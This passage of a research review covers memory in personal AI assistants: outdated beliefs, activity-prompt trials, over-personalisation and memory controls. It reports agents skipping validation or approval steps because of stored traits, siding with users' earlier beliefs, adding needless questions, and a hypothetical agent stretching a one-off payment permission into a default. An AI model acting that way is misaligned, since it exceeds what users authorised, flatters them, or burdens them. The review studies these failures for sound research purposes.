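Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases and compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem. StateGraph had an F1 score, which penalises both missed entries and wrongly flagged ones, of 79.5, compared with 64.3 for CUPMem. The gap grew from 6.9 points for entries one step from the change (82.7 against 75.8) to 26 points for chains of three or more steps (75.1 against 49.1). StateGraph also used about a seventh as many tokens as CUPMem.

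This evidence is promising but limited. Each distance had only 10 to 15 cases, all cases used one language model, and the researchers had lost their record of how many times they ran each test. On STALE itself, the two systems were practically tied, at 52.0% and 51.7%. Each STALE scenario involves one change and one outdated belief, so StateGraph has little opportunity to use its main advantage.

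### Why the same method gets different scores

CUPMem's score on STALE depends heavily on who ran the test. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, report the highest figure:

| Study | Language model | What it tested | CUPMem's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | All 400 scenarios | 68.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | STALE, with a rewritten CUPMem | 51.7% |
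| Xiong and colleagues | A Qwen3.5 model | 60 knock-on scenarios | 80.6% |

Wang and colleagues also scored the answers with their own measure. Xiong and colleagues turned each scenario into a story about an agent that leaves a team and returns after things have changed. So the figures don't show whether CUPMem performs better or worse with a different language model.

The choice of model can matter as much as the repair. In Xiong and colleagues' setup, with no repair, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 22.1% on knock-on conflicts and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%. The amount of history matters too. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, but Gemini was given the whole history, while Claude was given a short selection from a retrieval step that found both the old and the new remark only 58% of the time.

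Some benchmarks penalise a system for removing outdated facts. The system in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) lost 6.4 points on questions about updated knowledge in LongMemEval, an older memory test. LongMemEval accepts an answer that gives the outdated fact alongside the new one, so a system gains nothing by forgetting the old fact.

The 55.2% figure is also no longer a good guide to the best models. It dates from May 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4. The most recent models in these STALE experiments are Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-5.5 and a July version of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and none of them is among today's strongest. The *HorizonBench* results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon suggest that newer models still miss unannounced changes, though those tests were about preferences, which are harder to infer.

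### Discarding what still holds

Every scenario in STALE contains a change, and an assistant passes a direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. An assistant that doubted everything would therefore do very well on those questions but be tiresome to use. The user with the broken leg still owns a bike, probably still likes cycling and still lives the same distance from the office, and an assistant that deleted every entry about cycling would lose all of that.

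Similarity is a poor guide to which memories an agent should discard. *PACMI* (2026) tests for this with a hotel that has sold out. The agent's memory contains an outdated entry about the hotel and a very similar entry that is still valid. A system that discards whatever looks similar will lose both.

Wang and colleagues measured both over-invalidation, the share of valid entries that a system wrongly discards, and under-invalidation, the share of entries it should have discarded but kept.

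| System | Over-invalidation | Under-invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| StateGraph without the "would it still hold?" test | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| StateGraph, marking every dependent entry stale | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| CUPMem (rewritten) | 10.6% | 29.6% |
| Mem0, a widely used memory system | 17.2% | 44.1% |

Marking every dependent entry stale catches slightly more outdated entries than CUPMem does, but it discards almost five times as many valid ones. That is a poor tradeoff for an assistant whose user has spent months telling it things. CUPMem still leaves nearly three in ten outdated conclusions in place.

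Overall accuracy can hide this kind of loss. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, an agent that restarted with an empty memory lost every valid memory but still scored at least 96% overall, evidently because most of the questions didn't depend on those memories.

Checking answers carries the same risk. On cases without a relevant change, the earlier version of StateAuditor wrongly treated something as outdated between 5% and 58% of the time, depending on the type of case. The full system cut this to at most 5%, but also lowered the share of real changes it caught from 97.5% to 87.5%. It also rewrote about 80% of the answers that had no conflict, mostly to add a question for the user. Language models reviewing these questions rated more than half unnecessary. With the questions switched off, StateAuditor rewrote only 3% of such answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Sun and He recommend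 that setting where needless questions are a serious problem, which would include most personal assistants.

Telling a model to watch for changes doesn't solve the problem either. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gave models worked examples of how to respond when a preference might have changed. The models' choice of response improved by 4.7% for revised preferences but got worse by 3.4% for established ones. Prompting often made the models more hesitant in general, even with users whose preferences hadn't changed.

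A user's circumstances can also change back, as when a broken leg heals. Chao and colleagues timed their questions so that the new circumstances still applied, so STALE never tests whether an assistant suggests cycling again once the cast is off. CUPMem and TEPA archive outdated entries instead of deleting them, so the entries can be restored. But a user who recovers may never mention it, just as they never mentioned that they had stopped cycling. Expiry dates would help in some cases, as with the exercise planner, but agents often lose such limits. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that OpenJarvis, another personal agent, preserved them for only 4% to 11% of the stored suggestions that had them.

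## Advice that depends on the user's momentary state

Stress from a bad meeting may pass within hours, while a broken leg keeps someone off a bike for months. If an agent stores a temporary condition as a fact about the user, its memory is soon out of date. The rule-based exercise planner could even delete a user's goal because of a single sick day. For changes that last hours, the agent has to judge whether a suggestion suits the user right now. Researchers have worked on this for about a decade with HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bursts of activity.

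### Two hundred small experiments per person

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja et al., 2019) reports the first HeartSteps trial, which enrolled 44 adults for six weeks. Each participant chose five times of day, roughly the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each time, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk for a few minutes (30% chance), a suggestion to stretch or move briefly (30%), or nothing (40%). It tailored each suggestion to the user's location, the weather, the time and the day of the week. A wristband then counted the user's steps for half an hour.

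This is a micro-randomised trial. An ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment once, whereas this one did so at 210 decision points per person, so researchers could compare the same people with and without a suggestion. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, define the effect of a suggestion at decision point t, in circumstances s, as:

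β(t, s) = E[steps if the app sends a suggestion − steps if it doesn't | user available, circumstances s]

E is the average over users and over everything that s leaves out, including the prompts each user has already received. The effect therefore depends on the schedule of those earlier prompts. A suggestion may have a larger effect on someone who gets one every other day than on someone who gets four a day.

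The draw doesn't depend on how the user feels, so some stressful moments get suggestions and others don't, and the estimate of the average effect is fair even if nobody measures stress. But testing whether suggestions work less well when users are stressed requires recording their stress at the time.

The results also leave out some of the worst moments for a suggestion, because the app sent nothing if the user seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched suggestions off, which they could do for up to eight hours.

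### A strong start that faded

Over the six weeks, a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to a half-hour average of 253, a 14% increase that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%. Suggestions to stretch or move briefly had no detectable effect, though a step counter wouldn't record most stretching.

The average hides a steep decline. At the start, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66%, and a walking suggestion more than doubled it. Qian and colleagues analysed the 37 participants who completed the trial and fitted a straight line to the effect on the logarithm of the step count:

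effect on day d = e^(0.507 − 0.018d) − 1, where the first day is d = 0

This gives 66% on the first day and 16% halfway through. The line reaches zero after about four weeks and ends at minus 21%. The negative values are probably an artifact of fitting a straight line, but the decline itself was statistically significant (p = .005).

Walking suggestions also worked better at home or at work than elsewhere, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049) and came from an analysis meant to generate ideas for the next version.

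### Why a suggestion stops working

There are several possible reasons for the decline, and each would call for a different response from the agent:

- **Habituation.** People stop noticing a frequent prompt. The agent could pause or vary its suggestions.
- **Burden.** People notice the prompt but find the interruptions irritating, and they disengage. The agent should send fewer.
- **Changed circumstances.** The weather turns or work gets busier, and fewer moments suit a walk. The agent needs to update its user model.
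- **Internalised habits.** People learn to take walks without a prompt, which reduces the difference a prompt makes. The agent has done its job and could stop.

Gotzian (2023) proposes the last of these alongside habituation, noting that participants' overall steps stayed constant while the effect of suggestions shrank. This is weak evidence for the idea, because three suggestions a day at 167 extra steps each come to about 500 steps, which ordinary day-to-day variation could easily hide.

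There is better evidence for habituation or burden. By chance, some occasions followed many recent prompts and others followed few. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) found that when people had received more prompts recently, a new suggestion had a smaller immediate effect and they were less active later. Changed circumstances wouldn't produce that pattern. However, everyone starts a trial with no recent prompts, so the number of recent prompts partly measures how long someone has been taking part. The pattern also doesn't show whether people had stopped noticing the suggestions or were fed up with them.

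A later trial of text messages for people in cardiac rehabilitation had a similar problem. According to Healio (2024), Fitbit users showed no benefit after 30 days. Among Apple Watch users, the gain was about 1% from day 31 to day 120, then 6% from day 121 to day 182. Simple habituation would not easily explain a late recovery, but the margin of error for the 6% gain extended to zero.

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares when participants walked in two HeartSteps trials. In Seattle, activity peaked once, around the middle of the day. In a later trial in Southern California, which began after the pandemic started, it peaked in the early morning and again in the late afternoon. Xu and colleagues suggest hybrid work as a plausible reason, although the participants and the climate also differed. An agent that had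 learned in Seattle to suggest lunchtime walks would have timed its suggestions poorly in California.

### A penalty for recent prompts

The second version of HeartSteps, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, learned when to send a walking suggestion. Liao and colleagues gave it a running measure of recent prompts, which they call dosage. At each of the five daily decision times, the software updates it:

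new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision time (otherwise + 0)

A prompt's weight in the dosage halves in just under three days. If the app sent a prompt at every opportunity, the dosage would climb towards 20.

The software then works out the chance of sending a suggestion:

chance of sending = Pr(f(s)·β > η(x)), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

Here f(s) describes the dosage, how much the person uses the app, their location, and how much their step count has varied at that time of day over the past week. The weights β turn this description into an expected gain in steps over the next half hour. The weights are uncertain, so the software calculates how likely it is that the gain exceeds η(x), the estimated reduction in later activity from sending a prompt at dosage x. Recent prompts can therefore lower the expected gain and also affect η(x).

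Every night the software updates the weights from that person's own data. It starts with estimates from the first trial, because learning from scratch would take more prompts than most people would put up with. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, acknowledge that this probably introduced some bias, because the first trial studied healthy people.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 keep the software experimenting. Someone in bed with flu will still get a suggestion about once every two days unless they turn suggestions off. But the software also keeps testing whether a person who has ignored it for two weeks has become receptive again.

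A bigger weakness is that the nightly update gives every past day equal weight. A week of suggestions ignored during an illness keeps lowering the estimated benefit for the rest of the 90-day trial, and keen responses from the first week still count in the last. Dosage can correct for some of the decline in response, but f(s) doesn't include illness, stress or tiredness, so the software can learn that a person rarely responds at 3 pm but can't record that they didn't respond today because of a migraine.

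Qian and colleagues conjecture that suggestions will keep working if the agent sends fewer of them when their effect declines. It is also hard to tell from one person's record whether the software has learned anything about them. *Did we personalize?* (2023) examines whether the personal patterns that seem to appear in some HeartSteps users' forecasts are evidence of personalisation. Since the software chooses partly at random and step counts are noisy, some convincing patterns will appear by chance.

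### Newer trials

Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, studied a separate set of HeartSteps messages that tell people to get up after sitting for a long time. To limit the burden, the designers aimed for an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person was sitting. How much someone will sit that day is unknown in the morning, so the software has to adjust the odds of sending a message as the day goes on. Among 82 participants, it met both aims on average but not for each individual. The study didn't test whether the messages get people moving.

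*Bloom* (2025) tested an activity coach built on a language model for four weeks. The share of participants who met the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% in the control group, so the two groups ended nearly equal. People with the coach made more varied plans, and their activity over the trial fell less than the control group's or rose slightly. This is encouraging, but the effect in the first HeartSteps trial faded out completely in about four weeks, and a coach's effect would need to last longer than that.

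Gazi and colleagues report that a fifth HeartSteps trial is in preparation. The team has dropped suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the outcome the software is meant to improve. They argue that people have to make such changes between trials, because software that learns only from its own results can't redesign the problem it is solving.

### How much of a person is passing state?

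An agent could do well with a fixed profile if people were much the same from one hour to the next. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary. They took 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different forum. Two programs extracted psychological clues from each post, one by matching words against lists and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then used the clues to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

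They treat each score as a sum:

score = stable trait + passing state + measurement error

The share of the variation that lies between people is then:

Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)]

Stable differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variation in what they expressed. Harry and colleagues attribute the other 72–74% to people's momentary state and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do.

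The formula doesn't support such a precise conclusion, because the 72–74% includes measurement error. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) makes the same point. Harry and colleagues reply that noise would not give such similar results on 26 different scales. But they also concede that their estimate of the variation between people contains sampling error, which matters a lot with only three posts per person. If the scores were pure noise with variance v, the average of each person's three scores would still have variance v/3, and an uncorrected calculation would attribute (v/3) / (v/3 + v), or 25%, of the variance to differences between people. The word-list method gave between 25% and 27% on every scale. If the calculation left this error in, as their remark implies, pure noise would also give very similar results across the scales.

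The two methods' scores for the same trait in the same posts also had an average correlation of only 0.06. Some of the signal must be real, since both methods measured more neuroticism in posts to a suicide support forum and more concern with security in posts about personal finance. But a post about savings will mention security whatever mood its author is in. The three posts could also be years apart, so some of the variation may be lasting change.

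*Personas Are Not People* notes that personality research finds most variation in trait-related behaviour within the same person, from one moment to the next. An agent that relies on a fixed profile will therefore miss much of this variation, though these posts don't establish that it will miss 74%.

### Do language models respond to state?

Harry and colleagues illustrate good adaptation with a student who writes to a professor twice, once in a panic and once confidently. The professor gives the same information both times but starts with reassurance when the student is panicking. To see whether language models do something similar, the researchers grouped the posts into six psychological types, such as "distressed-vulnerable" and "driven-assertive". They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models 127 questions, each with a description of one type or with no description, and compared the replies.

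The replies changed when the prompt described a user, but they differed little between types of user (p = .054). Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind", but the test may not be sensitive enough to show that. It used a general measure of similarity in meaning, so two replies with the same advice in different tones would probably score as similar, and a model that behaved like the good professor could appear state-blind. Of the 127 questions, 77 came from a set of opinion surveys, where it isn't obvious that an anxious person should get a different answer. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

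The second test concerned reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. Harry and colleagues gave three reward models identical replies and changed only the description of the user. Compared with no description, describing a distressed user raised the average score by 0.76 standard deviations in one model and lowered it by 1.08 and 1.12 in the other two. Describing a driven user lowered the scores in those two models almost as much, so their scores seem to depend more on the presence of a description than on distress.

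Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who trains an agent with these scores. The researchers propose giving a reply the same score whoever the user is, but this conflicts with their aim of having language models adapt to the user's state. If a panicking student needs reassurance first, a reply without it is worse for that student and should score lower. A language model could never learn to adapt in this way from a reward model that ignored the user's state.

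### Finding out how someone feels

All of this assumes the agent can tell what state the user is in. A step counter shows that someone has been sitting for 40 minutes but not whether they are tired, ill or in a meeting. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) explains that HeartSteps asked participants each evening how stressful or hectic their day had been and whether they had been ill or travelling, because the software couldn't capture this automatically. The answers are useful to researchers, but they come too late to inform that afternoon's suggestions.

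People also leave questions unanswered. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from ten participants in the year-long Californian trial, chosen partly because each was missing less than 40% of their key behavioural and psychological data. If records with gaps approaching that size were complete enough to select, an agent can't depend on having an answer when it needs one.

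Conversation alone doesn't fill the gap. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of messages between 38 students and a wellbeing coach built on a language model. Only 3.3% of the students' messages, about two per student, disclosed an emotion, and 12 students disclosed none. The students used this coach specifically to talk about their wellbeing, so users would probably disclose less to an exercise planner.

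The agent could ask about the user's state before each suggestion. Oba, Moriishi and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*, describe a pilot trial in which people report their momentary state and receive activity messages tailored to their answers. They note that earlier versions differ too much in design to show whether the approach works. Each question is also an interruption, and *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* cites evidence that people tolerate non-urgent interruptions poorly. If the agent adds five questions a day to its five suggestions, it could cause the irritation it is asking about.

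Inferring mood from behaviour or text avoids interrupting the user but intrudes on privacy. Harry and colleagues produced psychological profiles of 1,667 people from their public posts, some of which were on forums about depression and suicide. None of these people filled in a questionnaire. Some of the profiles may well be wrong, because the two scoring methods agreed so little.

A "not now" button requires much less information from the user, who can signal a bad moment without revealing whether they are depressed, busy or watching football. HeartSteps has had one from the start, but Meng and colleagues found that the later trials stored only a single yes-or-no record of whether a user was available. That record combined requests for quiet with recent exercise, recent notifications and a disconnected watch, so neither the researchers nor a future version of the software can use it to learn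 when people wanted to be left alone.

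## Stored preferences applied in the wrong situation

Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. An assistant that adds them anyway is making an error called over-personalisation, which means applying a stored preference where it is irrelevant or harmful. The preference itself is still accurate, whereas a memory that the user cycles to work every day becomes outdated when the user breaks a leg.

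### Why a similar memory may not apply

Similarity search can miss a memory that matters, as it often does with life events, and it can also retrieve one that doesn't apply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, set out the usual calculation. If q is the embedding of the user's request and v is the embedding of a stored memory, their similarity is:

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

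The score is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The system ranks the memories by this score and adds the top few to the prompt.

The formula doesn't account for who will read the answer or what the user would want that person to know. A note about a medical condition and a request for help with a work email can share a lot of wording, so the note may rank highly even though the user would hate to see it in the email. Once the note is in the prompt, the language model has to recognize that it should ignore the note, and models are often bad at this.

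### Impatient users and skipped checks

Zhang and colleagues tested three research memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that can operate other software, each with six language models. They looked for three mistakes:

- **Leakage.** The agent brings details from one part of the user's life into an unrelated task.
- **Excessive agreement.** The agent sides with a belief the user once expressed, although the question calls for an objective answer.
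- **Tool drift.** A stored personality trait changes the settings the agent chooses when it operates a tool.

In the tests of tool drift, the stored traits included being fast, concise, risk-tolerant or cost-conscious. The settings included how carefully to validate a change, how much to log, whether to undo a failed change and whether to wait for approval. A user who likes quick answers hasn't agreed to skip validation. A misapplied preference is also harder to notice here than when it puts a joke in a letter, because the user may never see the settings.

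| Mistake | Memory | Average of six models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | With | 27–31% | 1.5–2% | 19–26% |
| Excessive agreement | Without | 19% | 2.5% | 19.5% |
| | With | 40–45% | 7.5–8.5% | 37–42% |
| Tool drift | Without | 39% | 29% | 23% |
| | With | 61–76% | 37–49% | 77–91% |

(The ranges cover the four memory systems.)

Memory roughly doubled excessive agreement. It also made tool drift much more common, although the agents chose poor settings fairly often even without memory. GPT-5.1 almost never leaked unrelated details in conversation, but memory still worsened its choice of tool settings, so a model that avoids such leaks may still use tools poorly.

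The tool figures are less precise than they look. Zhang and colleagues list 105 test cases, but every rate they report is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests that each is based on 35 cases. A three-point difference between two systems may therefore come from a single case. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large for this imprecision to matter.

### Filtering memories before the model reads them

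Zhang and colleagues propose a small filter called MemGate, which sits between the search and the language model:

1. An ordinary similarity search finds a set of candidate memories.
2. For each candidate, a small neural network compares the memory with the request and produces a mask g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
3. MemGate multiplies the memory's embedding by the mask, number by number. This shrinks the parts that make the memory look relevant for the wrong reasons.
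4. It recalculates the similarity, ranks the candidates again and passes the top few to the language model.

The network learned from 1,640 artificial examples, each containing a request, a memory that suits it and a memory that doesn't.

With GPT-4o-mini running OpenClaw, MemGate cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. Tool drift fell less, from 62.9% to 54.3%, still above the 48.6% rate without memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool drift fell much more, from 77–91% to 26–29%, close to its rate without memory.

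MemGate hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's rate of excessive agreement on OpenClaw, which went from 33.5% to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the model's own tendency to agree, which training on users' ratings can encourage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate without memory was 25.0%, so 6.5 of the 8.5 percentage points that memory had added remained with MemGate.

On requests where a memory should have helped, MemGate reduced the failure rate on OpenClaw from 14.3% to 6.7%, so its gains didn't come from suppressing memory altogether. But as Zhang and colleagues describe it, MemGate always passes on the highest-ranked memories, however low their scores, so it can exclude an unsuitable memory only if there is a better one to take its place.

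### Jokes in a loan application

Filtering doesn't help an assistant that puts all its stored information about the user into every prompt. The language model itself then has to avoid applying preferences that don't suit the situation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

The researchers wrote 10 user profiles with about 152 entries each. Five entries in each profile were preferences about the role, style and tone of replies, expressions such as emojis, and a nickname. Ten models then wrote messages for 39 formal situations, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to an official. A preference for bold type might suit that message, but one for humour would not. Three of the researchers separately judged which preferences suited which situations, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

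The models applied stored preferences in formal writing where they didn't belong. One loan application to a bank opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", a message to an insurance agent said "It's Rambo here!", and a document about a legal dispute was written as a school newsletter. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so they didn't fail because they couldn't find the information.

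Yoon and colleagues measured how often each model applied unsuitable preferences and how often it applied suitable ones. They also tried adding an instruction to use only the preferences that fit the task. For the four largest models, the results were:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
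| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

A typical message had 3.3 unsuitable preferences to hold back, so even GPT-5.2 made more than one such mistake per message without the instruction.

Yoon and colleagues emphasise a trade-off: models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, fits this pattern, applying only 50% of suitable preferences and 38% of unsuitable ones. The trade-off nearly disappears among the four large models, which applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate but unsuitable ones at rates from 41% to 86%.

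With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro lost only 4 points on suitable preferences and gained more than 70 on unsuitable ones. This suggests that the model could often identify what suited a formal letter but, without the instruction, treated the stored preferences as orders. Yoon and colleagues are right that the instruction doesn't solve the problem, since models still applied 13% to 41% of unsuitable preferences, but it is an obvious thing for a developer to include.

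In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared, reasoning before answering increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. When they added the instruction to the Qwen model, the reasoning version used suitable preferences more often and unsuitable ones less often than the ordinary version did.

These are also the easy cases, because Yoon and colleagues excluded situations where people might disagree, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. A real assistant can't avoid such situations, and it may need to ask the user whether a familiar joke would help or make things worse.

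### Preferences that should carry over

Using each memory only in the setting where it first came up would avoid all these mistakes, but it would also make memory much less useful. Microsoft promotes memory in its Copilot assistant as a way to avoid repetition. An employee in Norway who asks about holiday policy gets the Norwegian rules, and someone who always wants small images for diagrams has to say so only once.

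Some preferences also matter most outside the setting where the user mentioned them. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who asks for help polishing an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. A rule that kept information from emails out of cooking requests could cause this mistake.

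Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. For each preference, they tested whether a system could recall it and whether the system acted on it in a situation where it should affect the answer. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy. Adding Mem0 raised the share for GPT-4o-mini from 16.3% to 54.6%.

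Every situation in this test calls for the stored preference, so an assistant that applied everything everywhere would do well. *BenchPreS* is a better guide for designers because it penalises both applying a preference where it doesn't belong and failing to apply one where it does. These errors also differ in seriousness. A user can delete a silly greeting from a draft, but may not discover a missed allergy until the meal is served. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to apply safety-related facts broadly and style preferences narrowly, and to ask before letting a personality trait affect a tool's safety settings.

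### How a workaround becomes a preference

Sometimes the user states the limits of a preference and the agent loses them. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that books work travel. The company's payment account is unavailable, so the user says, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." This permission covers one booking and depends on a temporary fault.

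The exception could then turn into a preference as follows:

1. The agent records that the user paid for a flight with their personal card, without the reason or the words "this time".
2. For the next trip, it proposes the same card.
3. The user accepts because changing the payment method is a nuisance.
4. The agent counts the acceptance as further evidence and proposes the card again.

After a few trips, the agent charges work travel to the user's personal card by default. The user is then lending money to their employer and filling in reimbursement forms, although the company account may have been working for months.

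The acceptances are weak evidence because the agent's own suggestion made them likely. Suppose a user who really prefers the personal card accepts it 95% of the time, and one who merely goes along with suggestions accepts it 90% of the time. Five acceptances in a row change the odds in favour of a real preference by a factor of:

(0.95 / 0.90)⁵ ≈ 1.3

An agent that ignored the effect of its suggestion might assume that a user with no preference would choose the card half the time. It would then calculate:

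(0.95 / 0.50)⁵ ≈ 25

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an agent can become confident from behaviour that reveals almost nothing.

Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to switch back once the company account is available again. This is a good solution because the agent can check the account and needs to ask only once. The agent could also store the condition along with the permission. In the notation of Wolff and colleagues' exercise planner, the rule would be "account unavailable : personal card / personal card", which stops applying as soon as the account works again.

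Other exceptions have no such end point. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, the user accepts a less convenient airport if it saves at least $100. On a later trip, the user may care more about a short journey to the airport, but there is no event from which the agent could learn this. They propose that the agent ask whether to keep the trade-off for future trips. If the user doesn't know yet, the safer choice is to apply it only to the current booking.

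*SPEAR* is a position paper and doesn't measure how often workarounds become routine.

### Memory controls in current assistants

Users can limit some of these mistakes themselves. The descriptions below of the main controls for ChatGPT and Claude come from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as those pages stood in autumn 2026. The descriptions for Gemini come from a March Google help page and Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026). The available controls vary by plan and country.

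| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Continually revises a summary of the user | Saves separate topics during chats | Draws on past chats, instructions and connected apps |
| Limiting scope | Unpersonalised temporary chats; project-only memory | A switch for each new chat; separate project memory if the user chooses it | A switch for each chat; a choice of connected apps |
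| Inspecting | Summary, plus sources under some answers | List of topics | Summary by category, with a history of changes |
| Correcting | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude | Edit or delete details in the summary |
| Switching off | Stops personalisation but keeps past chats | "Pause" keeps the memories; "reset" deletes them | Users can turn off personalisation or disconnect apps |

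Gemini also has a button that regenerates an answer without personalisation. This is particularly useful when an answer is over-personalised, because the user can see what the memories changed.

The default scope of an agent's memory can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project's memory as separate from everything else. By late November, Claude could use account memory inside projects and project memory outside them unless the user turned this off. Users have to repeat themselves less as a result, but Claude also has more chances to apply a preference from one project where it doesn't belong.

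By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics, including health. This protects users from embarrassing disclosures, but presumably also keeps Claude from remembering a peanut allergy. Users who don't want to keep explaining such things can opt in to having them stored.

Most of these controls apply to a whole chat, project or app. Someone who wants jokes with friends but not in letters would have to write that condition into the memory. A correction in Claude applies to every later conversation, which works well for a wrong address but is too broad for a preference that fits only some situations. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own support chatbots, wanted to block certain memories and reactivate them later.

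Switching memory off doesn't always remove an assistant's stored information about the user. If a ChatGPT user turns memory back on, the software may create new memories from old chats. If a user switches off the setting that lets Copilot make inferences from past chats, Microsoft deletes those inferences, but restores them if the user switches the setting back on within 30 days.

### Whether people inspect and correct their memories

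There is little direct evidence on how often people use these controls. Two studies of ChatGPT show that users rarely tell it what to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT created 96% of entries without a detectable command from the user. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), direct commands accounted for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. People have less reason to look for a memory they never asked for, but these figures don't measure how many look.

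A user who does look may not see everything. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary can omit details and that the sources under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. Google says that Gemini's label for answers based on saved information is occasionally wrong. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that assistants show which entries the user stated and which the software inferred, and separate temporary states from recurring preferences. That would make an entry such as "prefers personal card" easier to question.

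Telling an agent to forget something does not reliably work. *HEAMS* (2026) tested research memory systems with 100 requests, each to delete a fact the agent had been shown to know. The best system erased 47% of the facts, and another, Letta, erased 19%. Commercial assistants may do better, but a user who asks one to forget a preference still has reason to check the settings page afterwards.

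## Agents that relearn preferences from corrections

A user who asks an agent to forget an old preference usually has a new one for it to learn. Many users say nothing and start behaving differently, so the agent has to decide how much contrary behaviour justifies changing the user model. An agent that needs only a little can rewrite the model after one bad week, while one that needs a lot can keep sending reminders for a schedule the user gave up months ago.

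### Speed against stability

Suppose an agent records a 1 when John accepts a suggested run and a 0 when he declines, and it keeps suggesting runs while its estimate is above 0.5. The simplest estimate is the average of everything on record. If John accepts 100 runs in a row and then loses interest, the estimate after m refusals is:

100 / (100 + m)

This drops below 0.5 only when m exceeds 100. With one suggestion a day, the agent would keep recommending runs for more than three months. A longer history lengthens the delay, since the user would have to refuse 301 times to outweigh 300 acceptances.

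The usual remedy is to move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. This fraction, a, is the learning rate:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate)

On average, each observation multiplies the error by 1 − a, so (1 − a)ⁿ of the initial error remains n observations after a sudden change.

The drawback is that the estimate never settles down. If single observations have a random variance of σ², the variance V of the estimate levels off where the noise that each update adds equals the noise that it removes:

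V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = σ² × a / (2 − a)

| | Average of 100 observations | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New observations until less than 10% of the error remains | 901 | 22 | 4 |
| Noise variance, relative to one observation | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.333 |

At a = 0.5, the estimate is as noisy as an average of three observations. Suppose John still likes running but turns down one suggestion in five because he is busy or tired. Every refusal halves the estimate, so it always falls to 0.5 or below. The agent is in effect relying on John's last answer, and it will drop running about once every five suggestions.

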